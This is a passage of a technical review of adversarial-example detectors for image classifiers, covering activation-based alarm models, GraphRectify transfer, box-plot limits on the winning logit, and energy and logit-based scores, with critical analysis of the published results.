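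A detector that learns from examples of attacks might recognise only those attacks. To check this, Sperl and colleagues trained each alarm model on one attack and tested it on the others. The table shows the results for the smaller CIFAR-10 network. The percentages are calculated from the published accuracies and F1 scores, assuming equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures.

| Attack used in training | FGSM caught | DeepFool caught | PGD caught | CW caught | Clean pictures flagged |
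|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87% | 86% | 87% | 36% | 19% |
| DeepFool | 86% | 87% | 87% | 30% | 16% |
| PGD | 85% | 85% | 85% | 34% | 17% |
| BIM | 86% | 86% | 86% | 32% | 16% |
| CW | 64% | 56% | 59% | 72% | 24% |
| All five | 98% | 98% | 99% | 92% | 57% |

An alarm model trained on FGSM, BIM, PGD or DeepFool detects the other three attacks about as well as the one it was trained on, but it misses around two thirds of CW attacks. The second CIFAR-10 network shows the same weakness. On MNIST, the model trained on CW detected the other four attacks well, with F1 scores of at least 0.93, while the models trained on those four were again much weaker against CW.

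These tests support the claim that DLA detects new attacks whose effects on the activations resemble those of attacks it has seen. Sperl and colleagues conclude more broadly that DLA will most likely detect future, unknown attacks, but they mostly report averages over all the attacks, and the four similar ones dominate those averages. In Sperl's thesis, for example, the alarm model trained on FGSM has an F1 of 0.78 against all attacks together but 0.47 against CW alone.

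Sperl recommends training on all five attacks at once for practical use, but on this network the combined model also flags 57% of clean pictures. This is probably because it trained on about five adversarial pictures for every clean one, so the label "adversarial" was correct far more often. A stricter threshold or a balanced training set would reduce the false alarms, but the model would then miss some attacks.

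### Which attacks does a detector need to see?

Sperl also describes DA3G, a detector with the same structure as DLA that reads gradients instead of activations. The hardest unseen attack for DA3G was PGD rather than CW. When its training included DeepFool and CW but not PGD, its AUC on PGD was between 45% and 66%, close to guessing. When its training included PGD and one of the other two attacks, its AUC on the remaining one was at least 91%. Sperl's explanation is that PGD produces very confident wrong answers, for which the gradients almost vanish, so training on DeepFool and CW doesn't teach the alarm model to recognise PGD.

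DA3G also detects attacks better when it is trained on more examples. With 100 adversarial pictures drawn from all three attacks, its AUC was between 56% and 72%, depending on the network. With 1,000 it was 79% to 89%, and with 40,000 it was 93% to 99%. A developer can make 40,000 examples only of an attack that has already been described.

Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), a detector trained on fast-gradient and PGD attacks caught every CW attack in the test and at least 98% of three other unseen kinds. The published precision implies that it wrongly flagged 5% to 11% of clean pictures. Its accuracy was still 87% to 96% on attacks against a network other than the one used in training. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that process both pictures and text, and found that a detector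 trained on PGD alone also detected CW, AutoAttack and two other attacks well.

By contrast, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, which they trained on PGD, handled similar unseen attacks about as well as it handled PGD. But a CW attack under an L2 limit bypassed it about 95% of the time on both CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. This verifier faced attacks aimed at it, unlike the detectors that missed CW in Sperl's tests, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

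Papers use "unseen" loosely, so it helps to check which attacks a detector was trained on. To test generalisation, Ben Hmida and Khan train a detector only on white-box attacks and test it on black-box ones, then do the reverse. They don't count results from a detector trained on a mixture of attacks and tested on each one separately as evidence of generalisation.

### Does DLA only detect noise?

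Unlike Rossolini and colleagues, Sperl and colleagues checked whether their detector, DLA, was reacting only to the size of the changes. They added noise as strong as the attack's to clean pictures and mixed these with the original and adversarial ones. For FGSM, F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.90 on MNIST and from 0.82 to 0.79 on CIFAR-10. Noise therefore causes some errors, but DLA must mostly be detecting something else that the attack does to the activations.

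They also tried and failed to train an alarm model to recognise clean pictures that the network had misclassified. They take this as evidence that attacks disturb the dense layers in a way that ordinary mistakes don't. It is weaker evidence than the noise test, because the alarm model had few mistakes to learn from. One MNIST network, for example, misclassified only about 1,400 of its 60,000 training pictures. The failure still shows that DLA can't replace a monitor for ordinary errors.

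### Text and speech

DLA can be applied to networks that don't process images, as long as they have dense layers. Sperl and colleagues tested it on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The attack replaced words with similar ones until the classification changed. The alarm model used the activations of a dense layer with 64 neurons and reached an F1 of 0.96, or 0.97 in Sperl's later figures.

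The speech experiments used DeepSpeech, a network that transcribes recordings, and altered the recordings so that it transcribed them wrongly. Recordings of different lengths produce activation lists of different lengths, so this alarm model had to be a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. Its F1 score was 0.82 in 2019 and 0.86 in the thesis.

In 2019, Sperl and colleagues gave no false-positive rates for text or speech, and these are hard to infer from F1 scores. If half the recordings were adversarial, an F1 of 0.86 could mean that the detector catches 75% of attacks with no false alarms, or that it catches all of them but also flags 33% of clean recordings.

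### An attacker who knows about the alarm model

An alarm model is a neural network, so an attacker with access to it can use its gradients too. Sperl and colleagues tested this by treating the protected network and the alarm model as one system with "adversarial" as an additional class. The attack then had to make the system choose a wrong class other than "adversarial". The table gives the results from Sperl's thesis. Without the alarm model, the attack always succeeded.

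| Protected network | Successful attacks | Average L2 change without DLA | Average L2 change with DLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 44.6% | 2.17 | 4.42 |
| MNIST, simple network | 97.6% | 1.51 | 2.72 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 53.3% | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 99.7% | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Sperl concludes that DLA significantly improves protection because attackers have to change the pictures about twice as much or more, and argues that people can see these changes. Their visibility is doubtful on CIFAR-10, where even the larger of the two averages, 0.85, is only half the L2 distance produced by changing every pixel value by the usual 8/255.

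The low success rates on two of the networks aren't very reassuring either. This attack had no fixed limit on how much it could change a picture, and Sperl points out elsewhere in the thesis that such attacks should succeed if executed correctly. A success rate of 44.6% therefore suggests that the search often failed, and a better search might succeed more often.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues did not find DLA robust in their independent evaluation, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). DLA's developers confirmed the results.

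A detector trained on examples of attacks can learn which differences in the activations matter, whereas a model of clean data has to treat every kind of unusual activation as suspicious. However, the detector depends on which attacks the developer thought to include, and it is a second network that an attacker can fool. Training on more known attacks helps with the first problem but not the second.

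### Moving a detector to a new network

A trained detector is also specific to the network whose activations it was trained on. If the developer replaces that network, the new one will have different neurons, and even if the design is the same, those neurons will generally represent different features. Training a new detector from scratch requires making new adversarial examples and discards what the old detector learned. *GraphRectify*, from October 2026, describes a way to keep part of the old detector.

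Its detector represents each input as a graph, a set of nodes connected by weighted links. The graph has four nodes, one for each of four stages of the network, from early to late. To make a node, the detector reduces each grid of activations at that stage to a single number, then uses a small trained layer to convert the resulting list into 128 numbers. All nodes are therefore the same size, whatever the network's design.

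The links measure how similar the stages are to one another for the current input. If s_ij is the cosine similarity between nodes i and j, which is 1 when their lists point in the same direction, the weight of the link from i to j is

A_ij = (max(0, s_ij) + δ_ij) / (the sum of the same expression over all four nodes)

where δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same node and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first node has similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 with the other three. Its link to itself counts 1 + 1 = 2 and the negative similarity counts as 0, so the sum is 2.9. The weights are then 0.69 for itself and 0.21, 0.10 and 0 for the others.

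Each node then updates its numbers twice, using a weighted average over the nodes it is linked to. A final small network takes a summary of the nodes, all 16 link weights, and a measure of how much linked nodes differ, and outputs the probability that the input is adversarial. An attack could show up as an unusual relationship between stages. NIC's pair models use a similar idea, but this detector is trained on PGD attacks as well as clean pictures.

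To move the detector to a new network, the developer keeps the part that processes the graph and trains only new layers that turn the new network's activations into nodes. These nodes still won't quite match those the old detector was trained on, so a small correction network compares each new node with the old network's corresponding node for the same picture and adjusts each of the new node's 128 numbers by at most 0.1.

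### How much does the old detector help?

*GraphRectify* reports tests on CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and STL-10, a smaller collection of labelled photographs. It also reports transferring the detector between ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34, in both directions, and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, a compact network of a different design. In all the tests, the attacks targeted both the detector and the classifier.

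Without any adaptation, the old detector had an average AUC of 29.9% on the new networks, far worse than guessing. With adaptation it reached 87.7%, against 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. The benefit depended on how much of the training data was available for the move:

| Share of training data used | Transferred detector, AUC | Detector trained from scratch, AUC |
|---|---|---|
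| 1% | 76.4% | 78.9% |
| 5% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 90.3% | 85.6% |
| 25% | 91.8% | 85.4% |
| 100% | 91.8% | 85.0% |

Transferring a detector worked worse than training one from scratch when data were scarcest, which is when reuse would be most valuable. On STL-10 with 1% of the data, the transferred detector had an AUC of 56.4%, against 72.7% for one trained from scratch. Transfer helped most on house numbers (93.8% against 81.9% on average) and in the move to MobileNetV2 (85.0% against 78.1%).

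The comparison probably favours the transferred detector somewhat. Both detectors had the same training time on the new network, but the transferred one had already trained for at least ten rounds on the old network. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the detector trained from scratch had only five rounds, each limited to 2,560 pictures. This may be why it hardly improved with more data, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

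The transferred detector also requires running the old network on every input. If the two networks are about the same size, this roughly doubles the computation. A developer who replaced the old network to save computing time would lose much of the saving.

### The attacks on GraphRectify

The four attacks in these tests were designed to make the classifier wrong and the detector report "clean". They gave both goals equal weight and made changes of up to 8/255. The classifier got only 9% of the attacked pictures right, so the detector was tested mostly on attacks that had fooled the classifier. The transferred detector's average AUC was 83.6% against FGSM, 87.4% against PGD, 88.5% against a version of CW and 91.2% against a longer, more refined version of PGD.

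The refined attack was easier to detect than PGD, which is suspicious because it took 100 steps to PGD's 20 and should have been at least as good at evading the detector. The extra steps may have gone mostly into making the classifier's wrong answer more confident. If so, an attack that better balanced fooling the classifier with evading the detector could lower all of these AUCs.

The attacks may also have ignored some of the information the detector uses. *GraphRectify* describes the old network's nodes as "detached", which means that gradients don't pass back through them. This is normal during training, when the old network shouldn't change. If the nodes were also detached during the attacks, the attacks couldn't account for how changes to the picture would affect the old network. Removing these nodes lowered the average AUC from 87.7% to 81.9%, so part of the advantage could come from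 this gap in the attacks.

Even against the published attacks, the detector isn't ready to use as an alarm. At its standard threshold, it judged 70.8% of inputs correctly, compared with 66.5% for the detector trained from scratch. On an equal mix of clean and attacked pictures, that means its false-positive rate and miss rate average 29%. *GraphRectify* also includes no attacks under an L2 limit, the kind that got past Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier.

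## Box-plot limits on the winning logit

DLA and GraphRectify both need a second network and attacks prepared in advance to train it. The detector in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) has no second network and needs only clean data for setup. It checks only the logit of the class that the network predicts, and flags the input if that logit is higher than ordinary pictures of the class produce.

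The detector targets "over-optimised" adversarial examples, which an attacker makes by continuing to alter a picture after the network already assigns very high confidence to the wrong answer.

### How softmax hides the size of a logit

Ozbulak and colleagues start from a photograph of an arctic fox and three altered versions that ResNet-50 classifies as a radio:

| Picture | Prediction | Highest logit | Second-highest logit | Softmax probability |
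|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | arctic fox | about 20 | about 5 | 0.99 |
| Altered, first version | radio | about 100 | about 10 | 1 |
| Altered, second version | radio | about 500 | about 12 | 1 |
| Altered, third version | radio | about 4,000 | about 40 | 1 |

The three altered pictures have the same probability, although their highest logits differ by a factor of 40. No genuine picture comes close to such values. In an earlier paper, *How the Softmax Output is Misleading for Evaluating the Strength*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) report that this network's highest logit on ImageNet's validation set was about 52, and its highest for the class "radio" was about 23.

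Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and rounding can hide how large those differences are. With two classes, a standard 32-bit number records the winner's probability as exactly 1 once the winning logit leads by about 17. An attacker can then raise that logit further without changing the recorded probability.

An attacker can also produce huge logits with a modest softmax probability by raising two classes together. If the top two logits are 500.4 and 500 and all others are far lower, the top class gets a probability of about 0.6. When Ozbulak and colleagues ran such an attack in 2018, the probability stayed around 0.6 while the logits kept rising. A monitor for low softmax probability might flag these pictures, but it would accept all three radios.

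Attacks that aim for a particular class often overshoot, because each step tends to raise that class's logit. In a test on ResNet-50 with 1,000 adversarial pictures and 100 steps per attack, the average probability reached almost 100% early on, while the highest logit kept rising. CW raised it more than BIM, which uses only the sign of each gradient. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*, also from 2019, provides some outside support, reporting that PGD raised the mean of the logits in most cases on ImageNet.

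Overshooting can help an attacker fool a second network. In the 2018 paper, Ozbulak and colleagues prepared adversarial pictures on VGG-16 and tried them on ResNet-50. The further they pushed the pictures, the more often these also fooled ResNet-50, which is what a black-box attacker with a substitute network needs. But the rising logits they report are VGG-16's. A detector protecting ResNet-50 would check ResNet-50's logits, which may have stayed within the normal range.

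### From quartiles to a limit

Ideally, the limit would be the highest logit that any genuine picture of the class could produce. The training data probably don't include the picture that would produce it, so Ozbulak and colleagues estimate the limit from the spread of ordinary pictures' logits.

They take the training pictures of a class that the network classifies correctly and sort them by their logit for that class. The first quartile, Q1, is the value that a quarter of the pictures fall below. Three quarters fall below the third quartile, Q3. The interquartile range, IQR = Q3 − Q1, is therefore the width of the middle half. The limit for the class is

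T = Q3 + k · IQR

where the developer chooses k. The rule comes from the box plot, a chart that draws the middle half of the data as a box and treats points far outside it as outliers. Statisticians traditionally set k to 1.5 for mild outliers and to 3 for extreme ones.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the winning logits for a class have Q1 = 12 and Q3 = 18. The interquartile range is 6, so with k = 3 the limit is 18 + 3 × 6 = 36. The detector flags a picture with a winning logit of 100 but accepts one with a logit of 25, even though most pictures of the class have winning logits well below 25.

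Ozbulak and colleagues wanted a method that assumes nothing about the shape of the logit distribution, because they found that the shape varied widely between datasets and classes, and even between VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on the same pictures. Their false-positive rates support this. If logits followed a bell curve, about 0.35% of genuine pictures would exceed the limit at k = 1.5 and about 0.0001% at k = 3. On CIFAR-10, 1.7% and 0.07% did, so logits above the k = 3 limit were about 600 times as common as a bell curve predicts. On MNIST, only 0.1% exceeded the limit at k = 1.5, fewer than predicted.

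Stray values also have little effect on quartiles. Suppose a class has 100 training pictures with a mean logit of 15 and a standard deviation of 4.5. A limit set three standard deviations above the mean would be 28.5. If one picture had a logit of 500 instead, that limit would rise to about 165, and a limit set at the highest recorded value would rise to 500. The quartiles, and therefore T, would hardly change.

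The method needs very little computation or storage. The developer runs the training data through the network once and stores one number per class, or 1,000 numbers for ImageNet. Checking a new picture takes a single comparison. When new training data arrive, the developer can recalculate the limits.

### Few false alarms

The table shows the share of genuine pictures above the limit for different values of k. The last row gives the smallest k at which no picture in the dataset exceeds its limit.

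| Value of k | MNIST, LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.004% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.009% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.01% | 0.004% | 0% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest k with no false alarms | 2.2 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

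At k = 3, the false-positive rate is at most 0.07%. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, that would mean about seven false alarms per attack, compared with about 380 for NIC on CIFAR-10. This low false-positive rate is the method's biggest advantage, provided it catches a fair share of attacks. If it caught only one attack in 20, there would be about 140 false alarms for each attack caught.

Ozbulak and colleagues discuss these rates as results on test data, but according to the table's caption they cover training pictures too. The MNIST rate confirms this, since 0.004% of the 10,000 test pictures would be less than half a picture, while 0.004% of all 70,000 pictures is about three. So most of the pictures in this check had also helped to set the limits. That may not make the method look much better than it is, because networks tend to be more confident about pictures they trained on, and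 new ones should then exceed the limit less often. It is less certain how often pictures from a different source, such as a camera with stronger contrast, would exceed it.

The smallest k in the last row is more of a problem. Ozbulak and colleagues chose it using the test pictures, so its false-positive rate of zero on them is guaranteed and predicts little about new pictures. It also depends on the single most extreme picture in any class. In the invented class, raising k from 3 to 4.9 moves the limit from 36 to 47.4, even if the picture that required the increase belongs to another class. The quartiles were supposed to prevent one odd picture from having so much influence.

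More recent detectors often use a limit based on a chosen false-positive rate. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for models that process pictures and text. The detector counts the features associated with attacks that an input activates. Its limit is a percentile of the counts for a separate set of clean pictures, for example the 98th for a false-positive rate of 2%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a limit for each predicted class at the 95th percentile, and use a common limit if a class has fewer than 20 clean pictures.

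A percentile seems better for most purposes, because the developer knows roughly what false-positive rate to expect, whereas the same k gives a different rate for every network. But percentiles need a lot of data when the rate has to be very low. With a target of 0.07%, a class needs more than 1,400 clean pictures before one is expected to lie above the limit. The box-plot rule can set a limit beyond all the recorded values, although nothing guarantees that this limit will give the target rate.

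### "Space covered" is not a detection rate

To measure how useful the limits are, Ozbulak and colleagues generated 500 adversarial pictures for each class with BIM and CW. They used all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ten random classes of ImageNet, and set k to the smallest value with no false alarms. For each class, they took the adversarial picture with the highest logit, g, and calculated

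space covered = (g − T) / g

They then averaged this over the classes. The last column below gives the ratio of g to T that would produce that average if every class had the same ratio.

| Dataset and network | Picture size | Space covered | Highest attack logit, relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 28 × 28 | 26% | 1.4 times |
| CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | 32 × 32 | 68% | 3.1 times |
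| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 224 × 224 | 75% | 4.0 times |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 224 × 224 | 79% | 4.8 times |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 299 × 299 | 89% | 9.1 times |

Each percentage is the share of the range from zero to the highest attack logit that lies above the limit. Ozbulak and colleagues present these percentages as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, but they don't measure how many attacks produce logits above the limit.

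Suppose that, in the invented class with a limit of 36, one of the 500 adversarial pictures has a logit of 100 and the other 499 have logits of 25. The space covered is 64%, but the detector catches only 0.2% of the attacks. If all 500 instead have logits between 37 and 40, the detector catches every one, but the space covered is only 10%. Ozbulak and colleagues had 5,000 adversarial pictures per dataset and could have counted how many exceeded the limit, but they don't report that number.

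The result also depends on how far the tester pushes the attack. CW's K setting is the target lead of the wrong class over the runner-up, and increasing the lead beyond K doesn't improve the attack's objective. Ozbulak and colleagues used K = 40 for their 100-step demonstration, but don't give the value for this experiment or say how much the attacks could change each picture. Raising K could bring the space covered closer to 100% without any improvement in the detector.

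The third radio picture is an extreme case. With a limit of 50, its logit of 4,000 would give a space covered of almost 99%. The same network averaged 79%, so in at least some classes the highest attack logit must have been far lower.

### Does the method improve with picture size?

Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that their method detects more adversarial examples as image resolution increases. The highest attack logit was 7 times as high on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, and 200 times as high on ImageNet.

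A plausible reason is that, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, many tiny changes can add up to a large change in a neuron's sum, and larger pictures have more values to change. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 192 times as many as an MNIST digit. That is close to the factor of 200, but probably partly by luck, because the networks' weights differ too. CIFAR-10 pictures have only about four times as many values as MNIST digits, and their highest logit rose by a factor of seven.

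The comparison can't isolate the effect of resolution, because the pictures, classes and networks all change with it. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 gave different results on pictures of the same size, so the network itself affects the results.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) used image collections designed to isolate the effect of resolution. In one of them, the average squared change needed to reach the attacker's chosen class fell 26-fold, from 0.00255 at a resolution of 64 to 0.000097 at 400. Larger images therefore seem easier to attack, but it is unclear whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks themselves.

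This supports only half of the claim by Ozbulak and colleagues. A larger image gives an attacker more room to produce enormous logits, but doesn't make them any more necessary. The attacker can also use that advantage to fool the network with a smaller change, without raising the logits further.

### Wrong answers with ordinary logits

The limit is one-sided, since Ozbulak and colleagues were interested only in unusually high logits. It can't detect an attack that stops just past the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another. Suppose an altered cat picture gets logits of 14.1 for truck and 14.0 for cat. If trucks have the quartiles of the invented class, 14.1 is an ordinary logit for a truck. DeepFool is designed to stop just past the boundary, and so is CW when K is zero.

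A monitor for low softmax probability might catch that picture, because the probability of "truck" is only about 52%. But the attacker can get past both checks by changing the picture a little more. Logits of 22 for truck and 15 for cat give "truck" a probability of 99.9%, and 22 is still far below the limit of 36.

Ozbulak and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows about the limit can easily avoid it by capping the logit during the attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) criticises a different logit-based detector for relying on the common misconception that the peculiarities of standard attacks can reveal all adversarial examples. The same criticism would apply to a box-plot limit used as the only defence.

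They describe the limit as a first line of defence that needs little computation and removes pictures with logits above the limit before a more complex detector examines the rest. They also argue that it narrows the attacker's options, because an attacker who already has to keep the changes small and use whole-number pixel values would also have to keep the logit below the limit.

How much this limit hinders an attacker depends on what they need. Someone who prepares images on a substitute network, or needs them to work after being printed and photographed, may benefit from raising the wrong class's logit far above the correct class's, and the limit restricts that gap. It doesn't hinder someone who only needs a wrong answer, because reaching a lower logit generally takes a smaller change to the image than reaching a higher one.

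Ozbulak and colleagues also consider it unfair to the defender to assume an attacker who knows both the network and the defence. NIST's phishing example supports their view, but the attackers in it used no gradients, and there is no particular reason to expect their images to produce enormous logits. The filter seems best suited to an attacker between these extremes, who runs a standard gradient attack at a high-confidence setting and doesn't know about the limit.

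It's also unclear how much work the filter would save a second detector. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* tested detectors on cancer images, and all of them detected larger changes more accurately than smaller ones. Large changes and high logits probably often occur together. If so, the filter would mostly remove attacks that the second detector would catch without it. Ozbulak and colleagues left tests of such combinations to future research.

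### Adding a lower limit

The box plot also has a lower limit, Q1 − k · IQR, but applying it to the winning logit would achieve little. For the invented class with k = 3, the limit is 12 − 18 = −6, far below the altered cat's 14.1. That picture is suspicious because its winning logit is only slightly higher than the second class's logit.

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) uses this lead to find pictures that an attacker could easily push into another class. It studies classifiers trained to resist attacks, in which a small lead usually means that the picture is close to the decision boundary. When the threshold was high enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable pictures, at least 99% of the adversarial pictures tested also fell below it. However, these adversarial pictures were made to lie close to the boundary, which made them the easiest kind for this check to catch. The check also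 flags genuine pictures near the boundary, and an attacker can avoid it by moving a picture slightly further past the boundary.

*TERMon*, from September 2026, comes closest to testing limits on both sides. Three of the eight numbers it monitors describe the output: the highest softmax probability, its lead over the second-highest, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. For each predicted class, every number must lie between the 0.0625th and the 99.9375th percentile of the clean training data. These percentiles divide a total false-positive rate of 1% among the 16 limits. Since CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, about three lie beyond each limit.

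The monitor falsely flagged 1.03% of new clean pictures. In the attack tests, the attacker made changes of up to 8/255 and ignored the monitor. The monitor flagged 16.1% of the PGD pictures that had fooled the classifier and 1.3% of the FGSM pictures, so it did hardly better than chance on FGSM. With one range for all classes, PGD detection fell to 4.1%, which supports Ozbulak and colleagues' decision to set a separate limit for each class.

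The test checks the box-plot limit only indirectly, because TERMon monitors the largest activation in the layer just before the logits rather than the winning logit itself. Extreme logits would probably require extreme activations in that layer, though. TERMon flagged few attacks, which suggests that PGD and FGSM, at the usual limit on changes, rarely produce over-optimised pictures on this small network.

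An upper limit could still complement a check for low confidence. Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed attacks on CIFAR-10 against two output scores, the highest softmax probability and a score that uses all logits, and both scores had AUCs below 3%. The attacked pictures had higher confidence scores than the clean ones, so an upper limit on the logit might have flagged some of them. With both checks, an attacker would have to stay between the two limits, but nearly all ordinary pictures lie there too, so the attacker would probably still have plenty of room.

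### Other uses of quartiles and percentiles

*Alert-ME* (2023) describes a detector for text classifiers that applies the box-plot rule to attention weights instead of logits. A word's attention weight reflects how much it influences the processing of the other words. The detector marks a word as a possible outlier if its weight exceeds Q3 + 1.5 · IQR, unless the word is very common, like "the". It then combines the frequencies of these outliers with several other kinds of evidence, so an unusual weight doesn't raise an alarm by itself.

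A detector can also use the interquartile range itself as a sign that a picture is adversarial. *Segmentation Fault* (2021) builds on a detector called ML-LOO, which hides one pixel at a time and records how much the output changes. These changes tend to be more spread out for adversarial pictures, so their interquartile range is larger. A second classifier learns to separate clean from adversarial pictures by these ranges. This takes much more computation than the limit on the winning logit, because a picture of 32 by 32 pixels requires 1,024 additional runs of the network.

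*RangeAD* (2026) sets a lower and an upper percentile limit for every monitored neuron and counts how many activations fall outside these limits. This resembles the single-range coverage of Rossolini and colleagues, except that the developer can exclude the most extreme training values from the range. *RangeAD* recommends doing so when the training data may contain anomalies, for much the same reason that Ozbulak and colleagues preferred quartiles to the mean and standard deviation.

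An upper limit would also miss attacks that lower the logits. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts designed to make a language model give forbidden answers can sharply lower its logits.

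## Patterns across all the logits, and how they move under noise

The box-plot limit uses only the winning logit and flags only high values, but an attack can also leave that logit unusually low. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019) reports this for an MNIST digit network, whose highest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified digits, but 10.8 for successful BIM attacks, 8.8 for FGSM and 3.4 for DeepFool. Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that an attack can raise the wrong class's softmax probability more easily by lowering the other logits than by raising that class's logit. Since over-optimised attacks instead raise the winning logit, a detector may do better using all the logits.

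### Three scores from the same logits

Three simple scores serve as standard baselines for detecting unfamiliar inputs:

- The maximum softmax probability is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. Low values are suspicious.
- The maximum logit is the highest logit before softmax. Low values are again suspicious.
- The energy score is E = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … ), summed over all classes. High values are suspicious, and they occur when all the logits are low.

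The cat picture from the first section had logits of 4, 2 and 0. Suppose a second picture has logits of 10, 8 and 6. Softmax gives both pictures the same probabilities, including 86.7% for cat. For the first picture, the exponentials add up to 63, so the energy is −log 63, or −4.14. Adding 6 to every logit lowers the energy by 6, so the second picture has an energy of −10.14. If ordinary cat pictures have energies near −10, the first picture's energy is unusual, even though its softmax probabilities are the same as the second picture's.

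The scores are linked by a simple equation:

log(maximum softmax probability) = E + maximum logit

For both pictures, the right-hand side is −0.14. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses this equation to explain why softmax works poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Familiar pictures tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, and these differences partly cancel in the sum. In one real case, a CIFAR-10 network gave a familiar picture a probability of 1.0 and a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

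Liu and colleagues compared the softmax and energy scores on six collections of unfamiliar pictures, setting each score's threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures. On average, the softmax threshold accepted 51% of the unfamiliar pictures and the energy threshold accepted 33%. The energy score's average AUC was only slightly higher, at 91.9% compared with 90.9% for softmax, and it was lower than softmax's on house numbers and textures.

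The maximum logit helps most when a network has many similar classes. Suppose a network classifies dozens of dog breeds, and an ordinary photograph of a dog fits three of them about equally well. Softmax divides the probability among the three, so the photograph gets a low softmax score even if all three logits are high. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that switching to the maximum logit raised the average AUC from 85.2% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 76.0% to 85.8% for a network that classifies scenes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten quite distinct classes, the gain was only 0.1 points.

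All three scores miss unfamiliar inputs that produce confident logits. *CORE* (2026) traces this to the last layer, where the logits reflect only the part of the activations that lines up with the class weights. Over-optimised attacks are an extreme case for the energy score. An attacked radio image with a winning logit of 4,000 has an energy of about −4,000, so it scores as far more normal than any real photograph.

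### How well the scores detect attacks

These scores detect attacks poorly, even attacks that weren't designed to evade them. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) ran ten attacks against four ImageNet networks. The attacks under an L∞ limit could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The table gives the average AUCs, including those for their own detector, TriScore.

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
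|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.6% | 61.4% | 58.4% | 60.0% |
| Maximum logit | 54.8% | 69.3% | 59.3% | 59.7% |
| Energy | 54.6% | 70.3% | 59.6% | 59.4% |
| TriScore | 62.1% | 72.0% | 63.1% | 65.9% |

Energy is clearly better than softmax at detecting attacks only on RegNet, and it is clearly worse on ResNet-50, so its advantage with unfamiliar pictures doesn't carry over reliably to attacks. When the attacker targeted the score itself, over 99% of attacks got past both the softmax and the energy score in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests on CIFAR-10.

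TriScore combines an energy score with two measures of how fragile the prediction is. One estimates the smallest change in the late activations that would erase the winning class's lead. The other compares the probabilities for the original image with those for a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped copy. TriScore had the best average AUC on all four networks, but its AUC of 62% to 72% is too low for a usable detector.

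### Using only the most informative logits

The maximum logit score uses only the largest logit, while the energy and softmax scores use the logits for every class. High logits for the other classes make an input count as more familiar under the energy score and less familiar under the softmax score. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) found that the best score depends on the network. Softmax missed the fewest unfamiliar pictures on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3, and the maximum logit on Swin Transformer.

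Their method, ATLI, therefore chooses the useful logits separately for each network:

1. Sort each picture's logits from highest to lowest, and standardise each rank with its mean and standard deviation over training pictures.
2. Create artificial unfamiliar inputs, half of them by blending two training pictures from different classes and half by drawing unusual activations for the last layer before the logits.
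3. Measure how well each rank separates these inputs from training pictures, and keep the best 10%, or 100 ranks on ImageNet.
4. Give a rank a plus sign if its logit is higher on average for the training pictures, and a minus sign if it is lower.

The final score is the standardised highest logit plus the average of the selected logits with their signs:

score = t₁ + (1/m) × (the sum of sᵢtᵢ over the m selected ranks)

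Here tᵢ is the standardised logit at rank i and sᵢ is its sign. Low scores are suspicious.

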